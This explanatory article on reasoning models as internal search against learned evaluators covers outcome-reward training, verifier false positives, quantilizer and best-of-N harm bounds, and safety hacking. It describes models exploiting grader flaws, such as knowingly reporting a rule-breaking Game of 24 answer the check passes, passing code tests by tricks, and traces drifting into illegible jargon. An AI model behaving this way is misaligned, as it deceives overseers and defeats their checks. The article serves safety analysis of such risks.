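# Long chain-of-thought reasoning as internalized search against learned evaluators

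## What it means for a reasoning model to search internally

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known example, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training recipe for its own model, R1, in January 2025. The working often contains a search, in which the model proposes a solution, checks it, corrects it and tries again. Engineers could already get a similar effect from outside the model by drawing many answers from an ordinary model and having a separate program or model pick the best one. This method is known as best-of-N, where N is the number of answers. If training moves the search into the model, the model also judges the candidates, and whoever runs the system has to rely on the text of the working to learn which candidates the model considered and why it chose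 one.

### Policies, traces and outcome rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Sampling token after token produces a whole text, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over outputs, called the policy in reinforcement learning. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) treats the question plus the reasoning steps written so far as the state, and the next step as the action. The working before the final answer is the chain of thought, or trace. It helps explain the answer and also helps compute it. The network does a fixed amount of work per token and later tokens take earlier ones as input, so a longer trace allows more computation before the answer.

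DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives a clear account of training from outcome rewards. For each question the training program samples 16 complete outputs from the current policy and scores each one. It then turns each score r into an "advantage", which measures how far the output stands above or below its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs reach the right answer and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the right outputs more likely and those of the wrong outputs less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the accuracy scores don't affect the update. There is also a small penalty for drifting from a reference policy, but DeepSeek replaced the reference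 with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slows the drift without limiting its total.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct final answers and properly formatted output without constraining the content of the reasoning. When a trace that includes a false start and a correction reaches the right answer, training makes the whole trace more likely, including both of those steps. Over training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its outputs grew much longer.

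### Who does the scoring

The outer evaluator is whatever scores outputs from outside the model, in training or when selecting among samples. Some outer evaluators are programmatic checks. In mathematics, as *TinyV* (2025) describes it, the program compares the model's answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 otherwise; for code, the program runs a test suite. Such checks tend to err by rejecting good answers, for instance when a correct answer includes ordinary language that the program cannot match. They also exist only where somebody can write down what counts as correct. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that developers have turned to learned evaluators for harder or more open domains. These include reward models, which are networks trained to predict a quality score, and LLM judges, which are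 language models asked to grade. A judge may mark an output against each criterion in a rubric, and the training program then adds the marks into one reward, as in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Learned evaluators often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, cites an LLM verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. Some false positives are easy to trigger. Single symbols, or stock phrases that open a piece of reasoning, raised Llama-3-70B's average false-positive rate to 80.6%. But one reward model in the same synthesis accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. More importantly for training, an evaluator that is accurate on a fixed test set can still be exploited when a model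 is optimized against it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found model-based verifiers more accurate than rules in static tests but more vulnerable to exploitation during training. DeepSeek had already kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks, and in R1's last training stage it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

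This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The score is M = G + ξ, where G is true quality and ξ is an error. Choosing the candidate with the highest M favours both high quality and large positive errors, and harder selection brings more extreme errors to the top. The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors give only a very weak version of the law, whereas errors with a power-law tail thicker than that of G make score and quality negatively correlated among the top scores, so that selecting harder makes the chosen answer worse.

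### One puzzle, searched twice

The Game of 24 is a common toy problem in research on search: combine four given numbers by arithmetic, using each exactly once, to make 24. Take the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, and sample eight separate solutions from an ordinary model. Six of them miss the target:

- 8 + 8 + 7 + 4 = 27
- 8 × 8 ÷ 4 + 7 = 23
- (8 − 4) × 7 − 8 = 20
- 7 × 4 − 8 ÷ 8 = 27
- 8 × 4 − 8 − 7 = 17
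- (8 + 8) × 7 ÷ 4 = 28

The seventh, 8 × (7 − 4), makes 24 but leaves out one of the eights. The eighth, (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4, is correct. An outside judge scores all eight expressions, and a few lines of code return the highest-scoring one.

A reasoning model can instead work through the same expressions, in the same order, in a single trace. It calculates each value, notes that six results are wrong and that the seventh expression leaves out an eight, and reports the last expression. The answer is the same, but the model now does every step itself.

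| | Eight samples, outside judge | One trace |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The policy, eight times independently | The policy, each time with its earlier attempts in view |
| Who judges | The outer evaluator | The model's own learned judgement |
| Who selects | A program that keeps the top score | The model, by stopping and reporting |
| What the outer evaluator scores | All eight candidates | The reported answer, if anything |

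Internal search keeps earlier attempts in the model's context, which is an advantage because independent samples may repeat the same steps. Xiang and colleagues give this as one of their two reasons for moving search inside a model.

### Two senses of "internalized"

Writers on this subject use "internalized" for two different changes, and conflating them causes much confusion. One is amortized optimization, in which training makes highly scored outputs more probable, so that they appear without any search. Suppose each independent attempt at the puzzle succeeds one time in eight. Best-of-eight with a perfect judge then succeeds with probability 1 − (7/8)⁸, about 66%. If training raises the success rate of the policy's first expression to 66%, the policy matches best-of-eight in a single attempt, and its trace could be one line long. The other change is in-trace search, in which each proposal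 may still fail seven times in eight, but the reported answer is good because the trace contains enough proposals and a working check.

The terms "direct" and "amortized" optimization come from Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written before the first reasoning models. A direct optimizer, such as a chess program that explores a tree of moves, computes a good response to the situation in front of it. An amortized optimizer applies a mapping it has learned from situations to solutions. Millidge expected the two to differ in safety because an amortized system's behaviour should stay close to what its training data made likely, while a direct optimizer with enough computation can depart arbitrarily far from anything it has done before.

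Either change can occur without the other. Ordinary preference tuning produces only amortization, and Xiang and colleagues point to results in which the tuned model's single answer matches or beats best-of-N. Search alone requires no training, because a user can prompt an ordinary model to try several expressions and test each one. Millidge counts chain-of-thought prompting as a very basic form of direct optimization.

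Training can also turn search into intuition. In a January 2025 comment on Ryan Kidd's post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the writer Gwern suggested taking an o1 session that eventually finds the right answer, cutting out the dead ends, and training the next model on the clean transcript. Xiang and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, teaching a model to search. They would run an explicit search procedure, keep the runs that end in a verified solution, write each out as one long text with its exploration included, and train the model to produce such texts.

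Outcome-reward training can produce amortized and direct optimization at once, which makes the distinction hard to apply to real systems. It raises the probability of whole traces, so when successful traces contain search, training amortizes the search itself. The resulting policy reliably carries out direct optimization on new problems. Xiang and colleagues describe this as "an optimization over algorithms rather than specific outputs". Millidge thought that a fixed number of layers made powerful search difficult within one pass through the network, but he had already noted that search could form across passes if the model wrote down intermediate results for itself to read, which a trace allows.

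### Two evaluators, two kinds of error

The judgement that rejects seven expressions in the single trace is an internal evaluator. It may appear in words ("this leaves out an eight") or exist only in the network's activations. Its errors are separate from the outer evaluator's, but the two evaluators interact, as the puzzle shows.

Suppose the outer check computes an expression's value but doesn't verify which numbers it uses. Then 8 × (7 − 4) gets full reward despite the missing eight. In best-of-eight, this flaw matters only when such an expression appears among the samples. In a single trace, a sound internal evaluator rejects the expression, and the flaw does no harm. A poor one overlooks the missing eight, and the model reports a wrong answer by mistake. Or the model may detect both that the expression breaks the rule and that the outer check will pass it anyway, and report it for that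 reason. The outer check gives the last two cases the same reward.

Outcome-reward training does not train the internal evaluator separately. It reinforces whatever judgements led to reward, so an internal evaluator that starts out tracking correctness can come to track the grader wherever the two disagree often enough. An accurate grader instead trains it toward correctness. An LLM judge that scores the trace against a rubric can also reward the appearance of checking. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that rubric scores may credit visible self-correction and re-verification, which lets a model raise its score without improving the answer. A written check is therefore only weak evidence by itself that checking determined the answer.

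### Where the worry came from

Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of agents, made the pessimistic case in a short 2024 post, *o1 is a bad idea*. He argued that reinforcement learning brings back the old problem of value specification, in which the designer has to state the objective almost exactly right because the system optimizes hard for whatever is stated. In his view, models like GPT-4 had largely avoided this problem by absorbing informal human concepts from text, which are good enough for ordinary use but "not robust to optimization". His second complaint was about legibility. An ordinary model's step-by-step reasoning helps because of what it means in English, but training on outcomes rewards any pattern that improves the answer, including self-prompting whose effect has little to do with its apparent meaning.

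Not everyone who replied agreed. One commenter thought that models trained to reason out loud might be safer than the alternative, provided their traces stay faithful, meaning that they reflect the reasoning that actually produces the answer. Another doubted that the language would decay so easily, since backtracking depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining about which step comes next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had worked at OpenAI, ranked four designs from safest to least safe:

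1. Pretrained models with light tuning on human feedback, and most of the structure in outside software.
2. Models trained to write long traces, with measures to keep the traces faithful, such as paraphrasing them so that only the ordinary meaning carries over.
3. The same models without those measures, whose traces drift into a private jargon.
4. Models that reason in activations and pass no words from step to step.

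He predicted that ranking the designs by capability would give exactly the opposite order, and that companies would move down the list. Best-of-N belongs with the first design. Much of the disagreement about reasoning models is about how long developers can keep using the second.

Kidd, who helps run the research training programme MATS, was more hopeful in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. He argued that people can supervise more of a model's thinking if more of it happens in readable text and less in activations, provided developers do not switch to reasoning without language. He also expected reinforcement learning on traces to amount to process supervision, which he considered safer than rewarding outcomes. Kokotajlo objected that the training was in significant part outcome-based, and that mixing the two kinds of feedback could be worse than using outcomes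 alone because it makes traces less faithful. Kidd later withdrew the point in a note and said that more reinforcement learning on traces would be bad for safety. According to another comment, rewarding outcomes tends to make traces more faithful because it encourages a model to use its earlier tokens, but it also makes them less legible because it encourages strategies that a human reader may not recognize.

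None of these posts offered measurements, and they leave open three questions that evidence or proof could settle. The first, evaluator exploitation, is whether a model that searches in its trace finds the errors of its outer evaluator more readily than selection from outside does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), did not study policies that actively manipulate their evaluator, because their models were too weak to do so, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

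Monitorability is how well an observer who reads the trace can predict or detect what the model is doing, including any exploitation. Both Kidd's optimism and the value of Kokotajlo's second design depend on it.

The last question is how quantilization bounds apply to internal search. A quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under that distribution. Best-of-eight sampling has a similar cap of eight. If the base distribution was safe on average, the cap limits the harm that selection can add. When a model tries eight candidates within one reasoning trace and reports one, an outside observer sees a single sample, and it is not obvious what number should replace eight as the cap.

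## Theory of external search and the guarantees of quantilizers and best-of-N

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit the harm that a flawed score can do in *Quantilizers* (2016), a workshop paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer takes the most profitable strategy it can find, even if it would cause a crash. A quantilizer picks at random among strategies that are merely very profitable by the standards of some trusted source.

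### The quantilizer and its bound

A quantilizer needs a base distribution over outputs, a score, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the outputs by score and selects from the top until their total base probability reaches q. If the last output would push the total past q, the quantilizer includes only part of that output's probability. It then samples from the base distribution restricted to the selected set. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it comes closer to a maximizer.

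Write π₀(y) for the base probability of an output y and π(y) for its probability under the quantilizer. Inside the top set π(y) = π₀(y)/q, and outside it π(y) = 0. So the density ratio π(y)/π₀(y) never exceeds 1/q. Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Its expected value under the quantilizer is

Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q) c(y) = (1/q) × (expected cost under the base)

This proof uses the score only to decide which outputs are in the top set, so the bound holds for any score, even one chosen by an adversary. If 0.1% of base outputs are harmful and q is 1/16, at most 1.6% of the quantilizer's outputs are harmful.

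The proof requires the cost to be non-negative. If some outputs had large accidental benefits that offset the large accidental harms of others, the base distribution could have a low average cost even though many of its outputs were harmful. A quantilizer might then drop the beneficial outputs and keep the harmful ones.

If a designer knows only that the expected cost under the base distribution is C, no measure of risk is better than the largest density ratio. All of the cost might come from the one output whose probability the optimization raised most, in which case the new expected cost is exactly C times that ratio.

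Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is optimal for whatever ratio the designer allows. The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* restates the result: if no output may become more than t times as probable as it was, quantilizing with q = 1/t gives the highest expected score. Each output can have at most t times its base probability, and the probabilities must sum to 1. The expected score is therefore highest when the best output gets as much probability as the limit allows, then the second best, and so on until no probability is left. This happens once the chosen outputs have a combined base probability of 1/t, which makes the resulting distribution a quantilizer. The post also credits V Kosoy with the observation that varying t gives the best available trade-offs between the score and the guaranteed limit on side effects.

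This optimality result assumes that an output's true value is its score minus some non-negative amount of harm, and that the designer knows nothing about how the harm is distributed across outputs. A designer who can recognize some of the harmful outputs would do better to remove them first. The cap also applies to good outputs. If the base writes a correct proof of some theorem one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 writes one at most 16 times in a million, however accurately the score distinguishes correct proofs from incorrect ones. Quantilizing is useful when an output in the top few per cent of ordinary attempts is good enough.

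### The matching bound for best-of-N

The cap of N on best-of-N has an equally short proof. An output can win only if at least one draw produced it. Each draw produces y with probability π₀(y), so the probability that best-of-N returns y is at most

1 − (1 − π₀(y))^N ≤ N × π₀(y)

The density ratio is therefore at most N, and the quantilizer proof holds with N in place of 1/q. The same bound also follows without ratios, because the winner's cost cannot exceed the summed costs of all N candidates, and the expected sum is N times the base policy's expected cost. Both arguments hold however the judge decides, but they require every candidate to be a draw from the base policy. Training a model to search in its trace can break this condition.

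With N = 16 and a base harm rate of 0.1%, the cap on harm is 1.6%. The probability that at least one of the 16 samples is harmful is 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.588%. If the evaluator ranks every harmful output above every harmless one, best-of-N selects a harmful output whenever the samples include one, so the harm rate is about 0.01 percentage points below the cap. The rate stays at 0.1% if the evaluator's scores are unrelated to harm.

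Best-of-N can return an unsafe output with high probability even when its evaluators have small average errors. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, constructed an example with two possible outputs, one of which is unsafe and has base probability ε. A safety filter wrongly accepts the unsafe output, and a reward model wrongly ranks it first. Because both models are wrong only about this output, their root-mean-square errors are proportional to √ε and approach zero as ε does. Yet best-of-N returns the unsafe output with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 0.1%, about 4,600 samples bring that probability to 99%.

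### Measuring the change by KL divergence

Research on best-of-N often measures how much a policy has changed by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base, which is the logarithm of the density ratio averaged over the new policy's outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes an objective that rewards a high score and penalizes this divergence as central to most alignment methods.

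For best-of-N the divergence has a simple formula. Replace each output's score by its percentile u among base outputs, which is uniform between 0 and 1 if there are no ties. The highest of N such draws falls below u with probability u^N, so its density is N u^(N−1). The average of log u under that density is −1/N, which gives

KL = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

When outputs are discrete or their scores tie, the formula is an upper bound, because mapping percentiles to outputs cannot increase the divergence. For N = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

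That figure is a much weaker safety guarantee than the density ratio, because an average can stay modest while one rare harmful event becomes hundreds of times more likely. The table shows how high a base harm rate of 0.1% could rise under a policy that matched best-of-16 on just one of three measures.

| Measure | Value for best-of-16 | Highest harm rate it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 16 | 1.6% |
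| Average density ratio, over the policy's own outputs | 8.26 | 8.6% |
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 36% |

The middle figure follows from an inequality that Wachi and colleagues prove. Best-of-16 satisfies all three limits, so it never exceeds 1.6%. But a developer who only keeps a policy's KL divergence at 1.84 nats has a much weaker guarantee.

Whether a quantilizer or best-of-N looks better also depends on whether we compare them by KL divergence or by the largest ratio of an output's probability to its base probability. With q = 1/16, a quantilizer's outputs average the 96.9th percentile of base scores, against the 94.1st for best-of-16. The largest ratio is 16 for both, so the quantilizer scores higher for the same worst-case risk, as Taylor's result implies. But its KL divergence is 2.77 nats, against 1.84 for best-of-16, and a quantilizer limited to 1.84 nats averages only the 92nd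 percentile.

### Why more samples can make the answer worse

The density-ratio argument also shows how best-of-N can lose quality. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers a reward model whose squared error averages ε² over base outputs. Squared error is never negative, so the density-ratio cap applies to it, and its average over the outputs that best-of-N selects can be up to N times as large. The typical error on those outputs can therefore reach √N × ε. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the error can reach 0.2 at N = 16 and 1 at N = 400. An error of 1 covers the full reward scale, so a high score no longer guarantees a good output.

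Drawing too few samples has its own cost, because the good answers may not be among them. Huang and colleagues express this through coverage. Take some good policy as the standard of comparison. Its coverage coefficient C is the average, over its own outputs, of how many times more probable each output is than under the base. If the base solves a puzzle one time in eight, the policy that returns only the base's correct solutions has C = 8. With rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most a constant times

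C × log(1/ε)/N + √N × ε

The first term shrinks with N as sampling finds good answers, and the second grows as selection reaches outputs on which the reward model is unreliable. With the best choice of N, the shortfall scales as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in general, while the lower limit on the shortfall for any method that samples and scores is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage.

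When the good policy's average and largest density ratios are both modest, a well-tuned best-of-N matches the limit up to a logarithmic factor. Tasks with a plain right or wrong answer often meet this condition, because the policy that returns only correct solutions raises the probability of each by the same factor. For graded tasks, such as writing a proof that has to be sound at every step, Huang and colleagues expect the largest ratio to be much higher than the average.

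Khalaf and colleagues ask at what N true reward begins to fall while the score keeps rising, a point they call the hacking threshold. Their main theorem is that expected true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. That leaves four patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and steady decline.

The theorem as stated is too broad because it covers any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose an output is good if its score lies in the bottom 37% or between the 97th and 99.9th percentiles, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good output 40% of the time at N = 1, 13% at N = 4, 86% at N = 100 and less than 1% at N = 5,000, so true reward falls, rises and falls again. The conclusion that true reward turns at most once as N grows does hold if true quality itself turns at most once as the score rises. That is plausible for many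 reward models, but it is an extra assumption. Without it, a developer who finds a peak in tests with small N can't conclude that it is the only one. Even finding the first peak requires trustworthy quality ratings for a sample of outputs, and the tuning method that Khalaf and colleagues propose needs such ratings for a one-time calibration.

### Separating the cap from the number of samples

In best-of-N, a single number, N, sets both how much computation to spend and how far the policy may move from its base. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It gives no weight to outputs that score below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. It then accepts or rejects samples according to those weights. A separate parameter limits the density ratio, so drawing more samples no longer raises it.

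An experiment compared best-of-N with a more cautious method at N = 8,192 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, using the small model Phi-3-Mini as the base. Under the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base, while the cautious method left it about the same (+0.9%, within the margin of error). Under the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%.

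Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, start from a different penalty and end up with a quantilizer. They choose a level M and penalize a policy only for the probability it places above M times the base. Their objective is

expected score − R × (total probability in excess of M × π₀)

where R is the highest possible score. Moving a small amount of probability δ above the cap can raise the expected score by at most R × δ, and the penalty takes the same amount away. A policy that respects the cap can therefore always do at least as well, and among such policies the best is the one that fills the top outputs first. Sriraman and Block prove that the optimum is the base policy conditioned on a score above a threshold, with the threshold set so that a fraction 1/M of base outputs pass. This is Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M,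 though they do not cite her paper.

A quantilizer is also easy to run. It draws N samples, keeps the best N/M, and returns one of those at random. With N = 1,600 and M = 16, it keeps the top 100. If each sample has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and the evaluator ranks harmful outputs first, the 1,600 samples include 1.6 harmful ones on average, all in the top 100. A random pick from those 100 is therefore harmful 1.6% of the time, while best-of-1,600 with the same evaluator returns a harmful output about 80% of the time.

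Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about plain best-of-N than Huang and colleagues do. They judge a policy by its win rate, which is how often its output beats a base output in a pairwise comparison, and they measure the reward model's error by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. By these measures, well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two results are compatible because a small set of outputs with extreme rewards can dominate an average while hardly affecting the win rate. This insensitivity is a drawback for safety, since a policy can win 98% of comparisons and cause a disaster in the other 2%. A guarantee about expected cost is therefore more relevant to rare, severe harm.

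Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, keep the selection rule but change the score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to GSM8K training questions. Because the network predicts poorly on unusual responses, they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward to penalize the kinds of responses the reward model has seldom seen. They then return the response with the highest remaining score.

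With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generating the answers, selection by the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% accuracy on GSM8K and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty added, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell to 81.1%. The difference was larger on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks outside the predictor's training data, where accuracy dropped from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty added. Selection by the penalty alone, which picks the most ordinary-looking response, did best on these tasks and ended at 22.1%.

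This method does not improve the worst-case guarantee. It still returns the top-ranked of N draws, so the density ratio can reach N. Yu and colleagues prove an advantage over best-of-N only in a simplified linear model with strong assumptions. Outside that model, the benefit depends on the predictor rating bad responses as unusual, and it might not do so for a harmful output in familiar language.

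### Heavy tails decide whether harm grows

The cap limits how quickly selection can amplify harm. Whether selection amplifies harm in practice depends mostly on how the highest scores among bad outputs compare with the highest scores among good ones. Wachi and colleagues study a common setup where a safety model first rejects some of the N samples and a reward model then ranks the rest. They call it "safety hacking" when the selected sample has passed the filter but is unsafe.

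In the toy problem, 39% of samples are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Safe outputs have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model adds normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for unsafe ones. As N increased from 1 to 8,192, the rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. Picking at random among the samples that passed the filter kept the rate near 2.3%.

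By a rough calculation, 3,200 of the 8,192 samples are safe and pass the filter, and 80 are unsafe. The best safe sample scores around 1.5, while the best unsafe one scores around 2.6 because the unsafe group's noise is five times as wide. An unsafe sample therefore scores highest even though its group is 40 times smaller.

Controls that varied the noise confirmed that the effect occurs only when the unsafe group has an advantage in the upper tail of scores. When both groups have noise of 0.2, the trend reverses and more samples make the result safer. Unsafe outputs then score on average three standard deviations lower, so safe outputs outnumber them more heavily as the winning score rises. Wachi and colleagues prove in general that if unsafe outputs that pass the filter have the heavier upper tail of scores, the probability of selecting one approaches 1 as N grows, however rare they are.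 This is consistent with the cap of N times the base rate, because with 1% unsafe outputs in the base, the cap reaches 100% at N = 100 and rules nothing out from there on.

Their experiment with language models found a smaller effect that depended on the evaluator. They drew 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with the safety model Llama Guard, and used a separate classifier to decide which survivors were unsafe. When the reward model Beaver ranked the survivors, safety hacking rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. When they replaced Beaver with the reward model Skywork and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 6.8%. The filter's mistakes were identical in both runs, so the difference came from how each reward model ranked the unsafe responses that passed the filter.

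The same experiment shows that a cap can increase hacking. Wachi and colleagues also tested a version of selection that limits the average density ratio, much as InferenceTimePessimism does. With Skywork, its hacking rate at N = 256 was 8.7%, worse than plain best-of-N. A good evaluator moves probability away from unsafe outputs, and limiting how far the policy can move also limits this improvement. A developer who knows that an evaluator is sound in its upper tail does worse by capping selection, so the case for a cap depends on not knowing this.

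### What the bound never promised

The guarantee limits expected cost to a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, so it is weak when the base is often harmful. If 10% of base outputs are harmful, a cap of 16 bounds the probability of harm at 160%, which is no constraint, and an evaluator that ranks harmful outputs first would make best-of-16 harmful 81% of the time. The bound also applies to each prompt separately. A base model that is safe on average across prompts may be unsafe on a particular prompt, and the cap then multiplies that higher rate.

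Protection weakens when a system acts many times. At a harm rate of 1.6% per episode, the probability of at least one harmful episode in 100 independent ones is about 80%, compared with 9.5% for the base alone. If the harm requires several steps, the ratios for each step multiply. For example, if a damaging plan has five steps and the base takes each one 1% of the time, independently of the others, the base completes the plan once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 at every step could take each one 16% of the time and complete the plan about once in ten thousand attempts, a million times as often. To keep the ratio for a whole sequence of 100 actions at 16, a designer would have to hold each action to a ratio of about 1.03, which leaves almost no room for optimization. The designer could instead quantilize over complete sequences, but then the base has to produce good ones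 reasonably often.

A bound on expected cost also helps little where a single bad output would be intolerable. Suppose the acceptable probability of a disaster is one in a million per output. With a cap of 16, the base rate of disasters would have to be below about one in 16 million. Establishing that by testing, at 95% confidence, would require checking roughly 48 million base outputs without finding a disaster.

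## Theory of internal search and what remains of those guarantees

The caps on quantilizers and best-of-N are relative to a fixed base distribution whose harm rate somebody has measured or has reason to trust. Training a reasoning model changes the policy itself, so the choice of base is no longer obvious. A developer could use the model from before reinforcement learning, the trained policy, which is the one that runs, or the candidates that the trained policy writes in its traces, since the answer comes from among them. Each choice gives a valid bound, but the caps range from eight to numbers with thousands of digits.

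### What a KL penalty guarantees

Many training methods maximize

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. A formula gives the best possible policy:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and the optimum as the updated belief. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that π is the only maximizer. For any policy p, the objective equals β × [log Z − KL(p ‖ π)], and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = π.

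If rewards run from 0 to 1, the factor exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and Z is at least 1. The density ratio is therefore at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 this is about 7.4, so a harm rate of 0.1% under the reference can rise to at most 0.74%. At β = 0.05 the bound is about 5 × 10⁸, which is too large to limit the harm rate.

This cap holds only at the exact optimum. A developer may know only that the trained policy scores at least as high as the reference on the penalized objective. The reference has zero divergence from itself and the reward can rise by at most 1, so the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 1/β. At β = 0.5 that limit is 2 nats, which allows a harm rate of 0.1% to rise to about 39% by the calculation used earlier for best-of-16.

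### Right-or-wrong rewards

Dymetman shows that with a right-or-wrong reward, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on success as β approaches zero. Outputs that pass the check keep their relative probabilities, and outputs that fail fall to zero probability. This limit is a quantilizer whose fraction q is the reference policy's success rate, so the cap is 1 divided by that rate.

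The flawed check in the Game of 24 puzzle ignores whether an expression uses every number, so it passes two of the eight expressions, the correct one and 8 × (7 − 4). If the reference writes each of the eight one time in eight, the optimal policy writes each of these two half the time, four times as often as the reference does.

The guarantee is weakest on the hardest problems. If the reference policy solves a programming task honestly in 50% of attempts and passes the tests by a trick in 0.4%, conditioning on a pass raises the share of tricks only to 0.8%. On a harder task with the same 0.4% of tricks but only 0.1% of honest solutions, 80% of the optimal policy's outputs are tricks. The tests are equally good in both cases, but on the harder task most of the passes available for training are false.

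DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), loosens the cap further on hard problems. It divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which widens the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer from 1 to 2.3 when 4 of 16 outputs are right, and to 4.1 when only one is. At β = 0.5, the factor by which the optimum favors right answers over wrong ones rises from 7.4 to about 100 in the first case and about 3,900 in the second. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the optimal GRPO policy from these group statistics and proves that repeating the update brings the success rate to a fixed point above the reference policy's.

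Without a penalty, no such bound holds. Dymetman points out that any policy that always passes the check earns the maximum reward, including one that gives the same output every time. If the reference policy produces that output once in a billion attempts, the density ratio is a billion. Omitting the penalty is common. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero and cites other recent work that does the same.

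A small penalty may not prevent this collapse in practice, because a network may be unable to represent the conditioned reference policy. Dymetman's toy example uses three-token sequences that pass if the first token equals the last, and a policy that cannot look back two tokens. The reference passes about 35% of the time, so the ideal policy would multiply the probability of each passing sequence by 2.9. With a weak penalty, the best policy found for the limited model put 99.6% of its probability on one sequence, which works out to more than five times that sequence's reference probability. Most of the other passing sequences were nearly eliminated.

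The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real network shares what it learns across prompts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models training as a choice among strategies that apply to every prompt. Training multiplies the probability of a strategy by exp(τf), up to a common constant, where f is the strategy's average success over all prompts and τ is training time. Suppose ordinary reasoning succeeds on 50% of training prompts and a shortcut on 90%, and the model starts by using the shortcut 0.1% of the time. At τ = 20 it uses the shortcut about 75% of the time, even on prompts where the shortcut earns nothing. Under the per-prompt formula, an output with zero reward could never become more probable. Real models can partly learn which strategy suits which prompt, so their behavior should fall between the two descriptions. A low harm rate and a high success rate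 on one prompt are therefore not enough to bound the harm on that prompt.

### Training in stages

One argument from an alignment forum is that KL penalties gave the field something like quantilization by accident. Developers added the penalty because outputs became incoherent without it, and this meant they optimized a fairly safe distribution by only a limited amount. According to the same argument, they could also lose this protection by accident if they train in many stages and anchor each stage only to the previous one.

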